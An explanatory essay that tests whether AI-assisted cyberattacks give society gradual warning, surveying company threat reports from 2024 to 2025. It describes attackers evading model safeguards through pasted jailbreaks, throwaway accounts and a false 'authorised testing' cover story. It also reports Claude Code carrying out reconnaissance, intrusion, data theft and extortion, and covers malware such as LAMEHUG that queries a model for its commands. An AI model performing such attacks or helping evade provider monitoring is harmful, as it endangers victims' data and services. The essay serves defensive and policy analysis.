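# AI-assisted cyberattacks and the assumption of gradual warning

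## The gradual-warning assumption and how cyberattacks can test it

An AI-assisted cyberattack is an attack on a computer system in which the attacker uses artificial intelligence for some or all of the work. The AI is now usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The attackers, whom security specialists call threat actors, range from lone criminals and organised gangs to state agencies. AI companies and security firms have published accounts of such attacks since February 2024, so the public record covers almost three years.

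That record also matters outside computer security, because some plans for living with advanced AI depend on the gradual-warning assumption. This is the belief that AI harms will grow in visible steps, early enough for society to respond before a catastrophe. Under this assumption, an AI-run attack that makes a hospital lose a week of appointments is a precursor incident, a smaller event that reveals the danger of a larger one of the same kind, and other hospitals can prepare because of it.

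The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. If the gradual-warning assumption holds, precursor incidents would ease this dilemma by supplying the data while the damage was still small.

### What resilience strategies ask of a warning

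Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to withstand harm, recover and adapt. Resilience strategies assume that nobody can permanently keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it, so society has to become less vulnerable.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most systematic version. It traces AI harm along a causal chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, and the initial harm leads to a wider impact. Governments and companies can step in at the start of the chain by training a model to refuse harmful requests or by limiting who gets access. Bernardi and colleagues expect those measures to weaken as costs fall. The computing to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth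 of that, and by 2024 an estimated 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used.

Adaptation, in their sense, covers whatever society can do later in the chain from capability to harm, assuming the capability spreads. Their example is terrorists who use AI to attack critical infrastructure. States can make the attempt harder or riskier through agreements on prosecution and better detection of intruders (avoidance). Operators can keep the attempt from succeeding, for instance by using AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems (defence). If the attack succeeds, backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid can limit the harm (remedy).

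Responding to a risk takes time because society has to identify and assess it, choose a response, put it in place, measure whether it worked, and then begin again. Early information leaves more time for these steps, which is why Bernardi and colleagues want governments to set up incident reporting and companies to release new systems in stages. They do not assume that small harms will provide this information. Some of it can come from tests before release, or even from records of large training runs before a model exists. They also warn that AI may raise problems faster than institutions can implement solutions, and that some damage could be irreversible if a harm goes unchecked even briefly.

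In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also argue for resilience, but for a different reason. They argue that whether a use of AI is harmful depends on its context. In phishing, for example, an attacker might trick employees into giving up their passwords by finding likely targets on social media and having a model write a persuasive email to each. Neither task is malicious in itself, and a request for a persuasive email looks the same to the model whether it is for marketing or fraud. A model strict enough to stop the attacker would therefore refuse honest users as well. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the primary defences must be downstream of the model, in email filters, browser protections, secure operating systems and staff training. They would also give defenders powerful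 AI, so that they can find weaknesses in their own systems before anyone else does.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of AI's effects on the economy and society to unfold over decades, because organisations change slowly and test carefully where mistakes have serious consequences. But they do not claim that the dangerous effects will come with warning. They recommend early warning systems and mandatory reports of adverse events, and they also want society to prepare for shocks such as sudden increases in offensive capability, or the sudden spread of a capability after someone publishes or steals a model. In a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they tell policymakers to react nimbly to effects that nobody foresaw, and call prediction a false comfort.

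Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI adoption is slow is also hard to apply to crime. A hospital has to validate a new tool before relying on it, whereas a criminal can try one immediately and lose little if it fails. Bengio and colleagues observe in the safety report that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools because they lack standard quality checks, a constraint that attackers do not face. The constraints that Narayanan and Kapoor describe may well slow defenders more than attackers.

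*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) finds something close to the gradual-warning assumption, unstated, in current policy. Prevention and mitigation measures presuppose that people can identify new AI threats, rank them and address them before they cause harm. The paper objects that capabilities can emerge abruptly and that experts disagree by orders of magnitude about timelines. The closest to an open statement of the assumption comes from Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. They treat handling the cyberthreats that followed Mythos, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic, as preparation for the next generations of such threats, which is the logic of the precursor incident. But in the same passage they say that building resilience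 benefits from iteration "while also offering few opportunities for it", which amounts to doubt about how many chances to practise society will get.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

How long a warning lasts depends on how fast a capability spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out that the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any given level of performance falls steeply once somebody has reached it.

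A policy aimed at the frontier can concentrate on a handful of enormous computing clusters, but a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, gets cheaper to develop every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Restricting a fixed AI capability likewise becomes steadily more invasive and less effective, so it can provide safety only temporarily.

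Toner proposes using the adaptation buffer, the period between when people know a dangerous AI capability is coming and when it becomes widely available, to prepare. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. For cybersecurity, Toner sketches a large programme to educate and support the operators of critical infrastructure, incentives to build the newest AI capabilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and plans for recovery across the whole economy.

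Policy can lengthen the buffer between when people learn of a capability and when it becomes widely available. Developers can delay wide availability by keeping new models private for longer, and researchers can forecast specific capabilities and test for them so that people learn of them earlier.

Estimates of the length of this gap depend on what is measured. Toner writes that a capability that first requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. The Singapore Consensus puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run where the developer can't monitor or control them, 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the capability. The shorter estimate is probably the relevant one for cyberattacks, since a competent gang can rent hardware instead of waiting for a version that runs on a laptop. In June 2026 the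 cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action on AI-driven threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, read it as an admission that nobody can confine powerful offensive AI to benign actors any longer.

Toner does not promise that the buffer will be enough, since it may be too short or the overhaul of infrastructure too hard. The most troubling case Toner raises is that someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no time to prepare before the capability spread, because the models would be on thousands of hard drives before anyone learned what they could do. This possibility is realistic. The safety report by Bengio and colleagues cites cases in which outsiders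 wrote better software around a model and reportedly drew out more cyber ability than pre-release tests had measured. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people and is less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### Four conditions and a margin

For the gradual-warning assumption to be true in some field, four things have to be true of that field.

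1. Escalation is visible. Someone outside the circle of attackers learns of the incidents, and learns that AI played a part in them.
2. It comes in steps. Each stage resembles the next closely enough that preparing for one helps with the other, with no leap from nuisance to disaster.
3. It comes early enough. Defenders can finish their work before the dangerous capability is in general circulation.
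4. People act on it. The warning changes what companies, governments and the owners of vulnerable systems actually do.

The timing condition can be written as a subtraction. Take Toner's buffer and remove the time that the defence requires:

adaptation margin = (date of wide availability − date of usable warning) − time defenders need

A negative margin means that the warning came too late. A usable warning identifies the capability and the kind of system at risk. A general fear that AI will one day help hackers is not usable, because a network administrator can't act on it.

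Suppose a developer's tests show in January 2030 that its new, unreleased model can take over the control software of water utilities. An open-weight model matches it in October, so the buffer is nine months. The utilities need fourteen months to replace the software. The margin is therefore 9 − 14 = −5 months, and for those five months attackers have the capability while some utilities still run the old system. If the makers of the open model had held it back for another six months, the margin would have been +1 month. If instead nobody believes the laboratory result, and the utilities only take notice in July, when an attacker with early access shuts down one small plant, the usable warning comes six months later. Waiting for visible harm shrinks the buffer to three months and the margin to −11.

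Two simplifications make the formula too favourable to defenders. First, a state agency may have a capability well before it is widely available. Second, "time defenders need" is an average across organisations that differ enormously, and attackers can target the slowest.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason to doubt the common prediction in AI safety that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", will shock governments and companies into caution. In its game-theoretic model of companies or states racing to build artificial general intelligence, a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally. The harm therefore cancels out when each compares leading with following, so a warning shot that raises everyone's estimate of the harm does not change the pressure to race. Only a change in the payoffs, through legal liability for example, would alter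 behaviour. This result applies to AI developers, not to defenders such as a water company hardening its network. The company reduces its own losses, so the harm does not cancel out of its decision, and one would expect defenders to respond to warnings more readily than developers do.

### How an intrusion works

Most attacks that matter here are intrusions, in which someone gets into a computer network without permission. Intrusions proceed in stages: the attackers look for targets and weak points, prepare their tools, break in, secure lasting access, and then pursue their goal, such as stealing data, locking files for ransom or destroying systems. Defenders may detect and stop them at any stage, which is one reason a tool that speeds up a single stage does not automatically produce more successful attacks.

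Some intruders use stolen passwords, while others exploit a vulnerability, a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something the designers never intended. To fix a flaw, the vendor issues a patch, which every user must then install. Companies ship products expecting to patch them later, according to the law and policy forum Just Security, and users have for years taken weeks to months to install the fixes. Security specialists call this delay the time to patch. They compare it with the time to exploit, the period from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first use in an attack. If attackers use a flaw before the vendor knows of it or has had time to fix it, the flaw is a zero-day and the time to exploit is negative. Each flaw is thus a small adaptation problem in which defenders get a warning and have limited time to respond, and such problems arise thousands of times a year.

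Language models were first used in this process as advisers that wrote text or code on request. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools over many steps to pursue a task, so it can run a scan, examine the result and decide what to try next. Programmers surround the model with code that holds the plan and passes the output of each step to the next. Code that directs agents through the stages of an intrusion is called an agentic attack framework. Many of these frameworks began as tools for legitimate security testing. After mapping a year of AI-enabled threats on its own platform, Anthropic expects this surrounding code to become a better indicator of a dangerous actor than the techniques the actor asks a model for.

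An attack's level of autonomy is how much of it the AI ran. The safety report by Bengio and colleagues distinguishes three levels. At the lowest, a person runs the attack and uses a model for particular jobs, such as writing a script. In a semi-autonomous attack, the AI carries out most of the steps and people intervene only at critical decision points, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In an autonomous attack, the AI carries out the whole attack alone. When the safety report was published in February 2026, no autonomous attack had been reported in the real world, but that changed later that year.

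The levels make the idea of "steps" measurable, but they rank attacks by the AI's share of the work and leave out the damage. An autonomous attack on a neglected web server may do far less damage than an expert's attack on a power grid with a little help from a chatbot. State attackers cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities years before language models could help.

### Why cyber is a favourable case

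If small harms give useful warning anywhere, they should do so in cybersecurity. Attacks are frequent, so defenders have many chances to notice a change in method. Victims can also recover from many attacks. A company can restore its files from backups, replace its passwords and study how the intruder got in. It can't make stolen secrets secret again, and patients can die when a hospital loses its computers, but most victims survive and can describe what happened.

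Unlike with cyberattacks, there is no stream of minor biological attacks to learn from. Bengio and colleagues report that laws and treaties limit what researchers may test, that much of the relevant data is secret, and that studies often have to measure how well AI helps with harmless stand-in tasks. Cyber is therefore the easier case for gradual warning. If warnings fail there, we have little reason to trust them in biology, but their success would not show that they also work in biology.

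The third advantage is that AI companies can watch some of the attackers. When someone uses a commercial model over the internet, the company's servers record the requests. These records, known as provider telemetry, let the company detect misuse of its own models, block the account and publish what it found. But attackers who run a capable open-weight model on their own machines leave no such records, and even a well-documented rise in attacks seldom shows how much of it AI caused. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2025 of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how threat actors use AI, and what the public has learned since then has come largely from the companies whose models the attackers chose.

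## February 2024 to August 2025: from help with tasks to carrying out attacks

### What British officials forecast

On 24 January 2024, three weeks before AI companies first reported such attacks, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, published a two-year forecast titled *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The NCSC's analysts draw on classified intelligence as well as public sources. They use a fixed vocabulary in which a phrase such as "highly likely" stands for a set range of probabilities, which makes the forecast easier to check than most predictions about AI.

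The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, mostly by improving methods that attackers already used. It expected the clearest gains in reconnaissance (studying a target before the attack), social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and sorting through stolen data. Skilled groups would gain very little in lateral movement (spreading from the first machine to others on the same network), and novices would gain nothing. The NCSC thought it highly likely that AI would help only already capable groups with malware and finding software flaws, although a table in the same document gives novices a "moderate uplift" in such tools. It considered more advanced uses unlikely before 2025 and said they would require expertise, money and good training data.

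The predicted timing was largely accurate. Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed the use of AI for research and phishing within three weeks. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) described criminals already using AI to increase the volume and impact of their attacks. The first publicly known cases that qualify as advanced uses came in July and August 2025.

The NCSC was wrong about who would be able to do this. In the summer of 2025, one criminal was using a commercial coding assistant to move through victims' networks, and another, who apparently could not write encryption code without help, was selling working ransomware. Both used Anthropic's model Claude, and neither had to train a model. The NCSC had reasoned that a model could write malware that evades security filters only if it was trained on good attack code, and that perhaps a few states had enough of it. Instead, general-purpose models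 became good enough at programming that a paying customer could use them for these crimes. The NCSC had assumed there would be no major breakthrough in AI during the period and had said that this assumption needed reviewing.

Its successor, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out on 7 May 2025. By then, the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and the NCSC thought AI would almost certainly shorten it further. It saw only a "remote chance" that all defenders would have AI tools by 2027, so it predicted a divide between systems that kept pace and a large proportion that did not. It also thought skilled criminals were highly likely to work on bypassing the safeguards of commercial models, and Anthropic's disclosures confirmed this less than four months later.

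The NCSC also wrote that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely in the period to 2027 and that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. Autonomous attacks took place in 2026, so the forecast can now be defended only by arguing that they were not "advanced". However, the NCSC also wrote in the same document that "Technical surprise is likely."

### Five state-linked groups, February 2024

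On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and its partner OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that five state-linked hacking groups had been using OpenAI's services. Microsoft was then tracking more than 300 threat actors, 160 of them state groups. Its analysts noticed activity from infrastructure they had already tied to the five groups and passed the details to OpenAI, which closed the accounts. The names below are Microsoft's, and other security firms call the same groups by other names.

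| Group | Link | Use of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellite communications and radar imaging; help with basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on North Korea and drafting emails to deceive them; reading up on known software flaws |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Phishing emails, one of them aimed at prominent feminists; code snippets; ways to avoid detection |
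| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; scripts; translation and text for deceiving targets |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Questions about intelligence agencies and public figures; translating technical papers; fixing code |

A search engine, a translator or a junior programmer could have done most of this work. Microsoft compared Salmon Typhoon's questions to ordinary web searches, and noted that the model had refused the group's request for potentially malicious code. The two companies had found no significant attacks that used the models they monitored, and no particularly new techniques. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) added that this matched earlier tests with outside security experts, which had found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what free,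 non-AI tools already provided.

Only the tool was therefore new in February 2024. The groups and their tasks were old, and a person still did every step of the attack. Microsoft also started its search from the infrastructure of groups it already knew, so it could show that experienced state hackers were trying out ChatGPT but was unlikely to find newcomers.

One reason OpenAI gave for publishing was that watching how the most sophisticated attackers try to use its systems gives a signal about practices that may become more widespread later. This is close to the gradual-warning assumption. It assumes that new methods start with the most skilled attackers and then spread to less skilled ones, which did not hold in 2025.

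### Eleven more months of "no breakthrough"

In October 2024, OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reported that the company had stopped more than 20 operations that year, many of them propaganda networks. It described three hacking cases in detail.

A suspected Chinese group, SweetSpecter, had emailed malware to OpenAI employees, but security filters stopped the messages before they reached work inboxes. While tracing the infrastructure behind the emails, OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts that the group was using to research security flaws and to ask which topics would interest government staff. An Iranian group, STORM-0817, wanted help with unfinished Android spyware. It was also building a tool to collect details of people's Instagram followers, and the people it apparently tested the tool on included a journalist critical of the Iranian government.

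The third group, CyberAv3ngers, is linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and attacks the controllers that run pumps and other industrial machinery. It attacked a water authority in Pennsylvania in November 2023 and disrupted water services in County Mayo, Ireland, for two days that December. The group often relies on weak passwords and well-documented flaws. It asked ChatGPT about industrial equipment in Jordan, default passwords and errors in its own code, and OpenAI concluded that the group had learned nothing it could not have found elsewhere. CyberAv3ngers had done the most physical harm of the three groups, but a defender who ranked threats by how cleverly they used AI would have put it near the bottom.

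OpenAI still saw no evidence of "meaningful breakthroughs" in attackers' ability to create new malware. But it had learned of all three groups from outside tips. It explained that an AI company typically sees the middle of an operation, after the attackers have acquired email accounts and internet access and before they release the finished malware. That can be valuable, because OpenAI could watch STORM-0817 build its software and servers before they were in operation. It also means the company needs others to tell it where to look and what happened afterwards.

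In January 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) described a wider sample, covering state-backed groups from more than 20 countries that had used Gemini, Google's chatbot. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the report covered activity in 2024. Iranian groups were the heaviest users, and one of them, APT42, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian hacking groups' use. Chinese groups behaved much like a company's IT administrator, looking for ways to fix and automate their work. North Korean hackers drafted cover letters and researched jobs, probably to place workers secretly in Western companies.

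Google distinguished between attackers who use a model to speed up their own work, such as writing code or phishing emails, and those who instruct a model or agent to take the malicious action itself. The overwhelming majority of the misuse it saw was of the first kind. When Gemini refused a request, attackers rephrased it or pasted in jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) from online, but these attempts failed. Google compared the benefit for skilled attackers to that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two established toolkits that both legitimate testers and criminals use. It wrote that current models on their own were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities, but that it expected this to change as new models and agents appeared.

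More groups from more countries were now known to be using AI than in the previous February, but the tasks had barely changed. This was only partly reassuring, because Google had studied only conversations in the Gemini web application by groups it already tracked. It couldn't see whether those groups also used other companies' models or ran open-weight models on their own machines. For instance, it found little use by Russian state hackers, but it couldn't tell from Gemini's records whether they were making little use of AI or using someone else's.

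### Early signs of delegation

Two reports in the first half of 2025 hinted at the attacks that followed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), published in April, described a person with limited coding skills who had progressed from simple scripts to a program with a graphical interface for producing malware that security software would miss. Anthropic had not confirmed that anyone used the malware. But while the state groups had only saved time by using AI, this was the first of these cases in which it had apparently let an attacker do things well beyond their own ability.

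The case Anthropic considered most novel was a commercial propaganda service. Its operator ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook and had Claude decide for each whether to like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. This was the first public case in which the model chose actions as well as writing text, but someone who read only about intrusions would have missed it because nobody broke into a computer. Anthropic expected such semi-autonomous use to grow as agents improved.

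In June, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) showed attackers adapting to the company's monitoring. A Russian-speaking programmer was developing malware, which OpenAI called ScopeCreep, and hid it in a copy of a popular video game add-on. The programmer opened a new ChatGPT account for each small improvement to the code and abandoned the account after one conversation. OpenAI's automated systems still detected the activity, apparently at an early stage, and the company saw no evidence that the malware had been widely distributed.

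The same report covers accounts linked to two Chinese state groups. One user was researching how to use ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek to automate penetration testing, which is hacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The model would read the results of a scan, propose a command, and use the output to propose the next one. This is the basic loop of an agentic attack framework, and a group with a record of espionage was studying it by June 2025.

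OpenAI nevertheless repeated its usual conclusion that its models had given these groups no capabilities they could not have obtained from public sources. That was probably true, but it concerns only what attackers know. An attacker who automates the loop gains labour, which becomes important once the same small group can work on many victims at once. Since February 2024 the companies had been assessing whether models taught attackers anything new, and by that measure an attack in which AI entered every command could still show no new capability.

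### Malware that queries a model

In July 2025 Ukraine's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-UA) found a new type of malware, called LAMEHUG, which used a language model to generate its commands (The Hacker News, 2025). On 10 July, CERT-UA received reports of suspicious emails sent from a compromised account to executive government authorities. The emails impersonated ministry officials, and their attachment delivered the malware.

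The malware LAMEHUG carried plain-language descriptions of its tasks instead of the ready-made instructions found in ordinary malware. It sent these descriptions over the internet to a language model and ran the commands that came back. According to *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software*, a notice from Ukraine's state agency for information security (SSSCIP), it collected basic information about the infected computer, then searched the usual folders for documents and sent them to the attackers. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, calls it the first known malware to build AI into an attack this way.

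Any competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, so the model added nothing to what the malware could steal. It probably helped with concealment, because antivirus programs often recognise malware by fixed pieces of code, and commands that a model writes afresh each time give them less to recognise. But the malware stops working if it loses its connection to the model. The model only translated fixed instructions into code, and didn't choose victims or decide what to steal.

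CERT-UA attributed LAMEHUG with moderate confidence to APT28, the Russian group also called Forest Blizzard. In February 2024, Microsoft had reported that this group was asking chatbots about radar and basic scripts. Within about a year and a half, the group had gone from exploring chatbots to putting a model inside malware and sending it to a government at war. In this case, Microsoft's early disclosure did identify a group that would go further.

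LAMEHUG queried Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New "LameHug" Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't control that model, so they would have had no record of the requests. Ukraine learned of the attack because people reported strange emails. The use of an outside model also helps explain why Google had seen so little of Russian state hackers on Gemini.

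Six weeks later a second case seemed to confirm the trend. On 27 August 2025 ESET (2025), a Slovak security company, reported PromptLock, the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware normally encrypts a victim's files, and the criminals demand money for the key. PromptLock used a freely available model to write its scripts as it ran and to decide whether to steal or encrypt files. This gave the model more discretion than LAMEHUG did.

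NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues at the engineering school built PromptLock to demonstrate that a language model could carry out a complete attack. ESET had found samples on VirusTotal, a website where people submit suspicious files for scanning. Its first announcement already called PromptLock a proof of concept, and ESET added an update about the university's study on 3 September.

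The difference between LAMEHUG and PromptLock matters to anyone who treats incidents as warnings. LAMEHUG shows what a state group was willing to send to real targets. PromptLock, which came from a university and had no victims, is evidence of what was technically possible in 2025. Counting it as an attack would overstate how far criminals had got by that summer, but it was just as real a warning to defenders.

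By November 2025 Google had changed its assessment. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) wrote that within the last year adversaries had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains and were deploying new AI-enabled malware in active operations. Joyce, the vice-president for Google Threat Intelligence, wrote a little more cautiously that attackers were "experimenting with deploying" such malware. Less than a year earlier, Google had reported seeing no sign of novel capabilities.

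### "Vibe hacking": one criminal and at least 17 organisations

The largest change appeared in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025). Its main case is a criminal, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-2002, who stole data from organisations in several countries using Claude Code, a programming agent that can write commands and run them on the user's computer. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the organisations paid. The report calls this "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", in which a person only describes the result they want and an AI writes the code.

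The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions, a defence contractor and a financial institution. The stolen data included patient information, bank details, social security numbers and export-controlled defence documents. Anthropic says the attacks took place within about a month.

The criminal's known contribution was mostly direction. He or she gave Claude a standing file of instructions that listed preferred methods and which kinds of target to prioritise, along with a cover story that this was authorised security testing. Claude then took part in every stage:

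- **Reconnaissance.** It scanned thousands of the gateways through which employees log in from outside, and sorted the vulnerable ones by country and technology.
- **Intrusion.** During live break-ins it identified the most important machines, extracted passwords and gave guidance on how to spread further.
- **Evasion.** It disguised the attack tools as legitimate software, and when the first attempts failed it supplied other methods.
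- **Data theft.** It extracted the victims' records and organised them by what could be sold or used as a threat.
- **Extortion.** It worked out ransom amounts from the stolen financial data and wrote a note for each victim, with deadlines and threats that fitted the regulations of the victim's industry.

The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, although the report's opening summary mentions demands of over $500,000. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

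How much Claude did on its own is harder to establish. Anthropic writes that Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to enter a network and what to take. But in describing the individual stages, Anthropic often uses milder words, such as "assistance" and "guidance", and it doesn't estimate how often the human stepped in. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, made the strongest claim. In a Verge interview quoted by OODA Loop, he said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". The case seems to lie at the lower end of semi-autonomous on the three-level scale in the safety report by Bengio and colleagues. Outsiders can't check this, because the prompts and ransom notes in Anthropic's report are simulations it wrote for illustration.

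Shorter accounts of the operation describe its effect on victims with more certainty than the full report, which describes it as "potentially affecting" at least 17 organisations. In the shorter summary by Anthropic (2025), the criminal targeted at least 17, and OODA Loop's item calls them "hacked parties". Some targeted organisations may have kept the criminal out, so 17 is better read as the size of the campaign than as the number of successful break-ins.

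Even on a cautious reading, this was an escalation in two respects. The agent acted inside victims' networks, which none of the earlier reports had described, and one person ran a campaign that Klein judged would otherwise have needed a team. The techniques were familiar. The attacker was a criminal after money, with no known state backing, and OpenAI had not expected such an actor to adopt new practices first.

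### Ransomware for sale and jobs under false names

In Anthropic's ransomware case, a seller in the UK had been offering ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a kit with a console for managing victims cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. Anthropic concluded from the seller's requests that they could not write the encryption or fix technical problems without Claude, though they may have known more than the requests showed. Criminals had rented out ransomware for years, but this seller apparently lacked the skills to make it on their own. Each sale could also pass the capability to people who had never used a language model. Anthropic reports no victims of this ransomware.

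In another case, a Russian-speaking developer who did understand Windows internals used Claude to write malware. Samples appeared on VirusTotal within two hours. They were submitted from Russia, Ukraine and the UK, which suggests someone may have been using the malware against real targets.

North Korean operatives take remote technology jobs under false identities, and their salaries help pay for the country's weapons programmes. This fraud predates language models, and the FBI estimates that it brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The regime used to train these workers for years at elite universities, which limited how many it could send. The users Anthropic observed seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without Claude, yet they were passing interviews and holding jobs, including some, according to public reporting, at Fortune 500 companies.

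About 80% of the North Korean workers' use of Claude was consistent with doing jobs they already held. In Anthropic's breakdown, 61% of the activity was building the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% was general programming, 10% was preparing for interviews and 3% was work on servers. OpenAI had described similar schemes in June, in which operators generated résumés automatically, but it could not assess whether the schemes succeeded. New evidence in August indicated that, because of AI, the number of fraudulent workers no longer depended on how many experts North Korea could train. For an employer, the effect resembles an intrusion, because someone working for a hostile state gets a company laptop and a password.

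### How long the attackers went unnoticed

Anthropic also reported on a Chinese group that had used Claude throughout a nine-month campaign against Vietnam. The group appears to have compromised major telecommunications providers, government databases and agricultural management systems. Claude wrote the group's scanning tools, analysed what they found and advised on next steps, but it worked as an assistant, with much less freedom than in the extortion case. The MITRE catalogue divides attacks into 14 kinds of activity, and the group used Claude for 12 of them.

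A nine-month campaign that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025 must have begun in 2024. A state group was therefore already using Claude in nearly every part of an operation around the time that OpenAI and Google were publishing their reassuring reports. Those reports were accurate about ChatGPT and Gemini but did not cover Claude.

Anthropic discovered both this group and the extortionist through what it calls ad hoc threat hunting, in which investigators actively search for misuse. Its routine automated checks had evidently not stopped either of them. Anthropic improved its defences after each incident. In the extortionist's case, it banned the accounts, built a classifier (an automated filter) for that kind of activity and shared technical details with the authorities.

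Automated checks stopped a North Korean group from using Claude. The group uses fake job interviews to infect software developers' computers. In October 2024 it opened four accounts with Anthropic. The company's systems immediately banned two, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. But it carried on without Claude, developed new malware and, according to outside researchers, compromised more than 140 victims.

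### What a defender could have inferred by August 2025

By the end of August 2025, the most practical lesson from these reports for people running a hospital's or a town's computers was that a small organisation could no longer count on being too unimportant for a capable attacker. Skilled attackers had been scarce, so extortion gangs had to choose their targets. GTG-2002 instead scanned thousands of gateways and attacked whichever ones were open.

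The reports gave no reason to wait for new defensive technology. The attackers got in through exposed gateways, stolen passwords and deceptive emails, as they had for years. When Microsoft disclosed the first five groups in February 2024, it recommended multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and that advice was still good eighteen months later. But defenders had less time to act. Attackers were exploiting new flaws within days, so an organisation that took weeks to install a patch was already too slow, and agents that scan the internet for vulnerable systems would make this worse.

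A careful reader would also have stopped treating an AI company's report of little misuse as evidence that little was happening. Although company reports were good evidence of what attackers could do, they were a poor basis for estimating how many were doing it. APT28 had used an open-weight model, the campaign in Vietnam had lasted nine months, and the ransomware seller had been in business for about seven months before Anthropic described the case.

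By June a user linked to Chinese state hackers was studying how to let a model run an attack in a loop, and by August a criminal had shown that an agent could do much of this against real victims. Anyone who had read both reports could have guessed that a state group would combine the two. But neither report indicated when this would happen, and the NCSC's May forecast suggested a longer wait.

The first usable warning about agents that break into networks was a report about a criminal who had already done it with a publicly available product, so for this capability Toner's adaptation buffer was zero at best. Anthropic could still provide some protection by banning accounts and tightening its filters, but any organisation that strengthened its defences in response to the report began after the attackers had. The espionage campaign that Claude largely ran began in September.

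## September to November 2025: the espionage campaign run largely by Claude

In mid-September 2025, one of Anthropic's automated monitoring systems flagged suspicious use of Claude Code, the programming agent that the extortionist had used that summer. The company investigated for the next ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, warning affected organisations and contacting the authorities. It made the case public on 13 November.

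According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations in several countries. The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It said the victims included major technology companies and government agencies, but did not name them. It also found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams after collecting the intelligence it wanted. Banning the group's accounts stopped it from using Claude through them, but would not by itself have removed any such teams from the victims' networks.

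Anthropic's report attributed the campaign to China "with high confidence" but gave no reasons. On 14 November, China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the report, objected to accusations made without evidence and said that China opposed hacking, according to a New York Times article republished in The Star as *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025).

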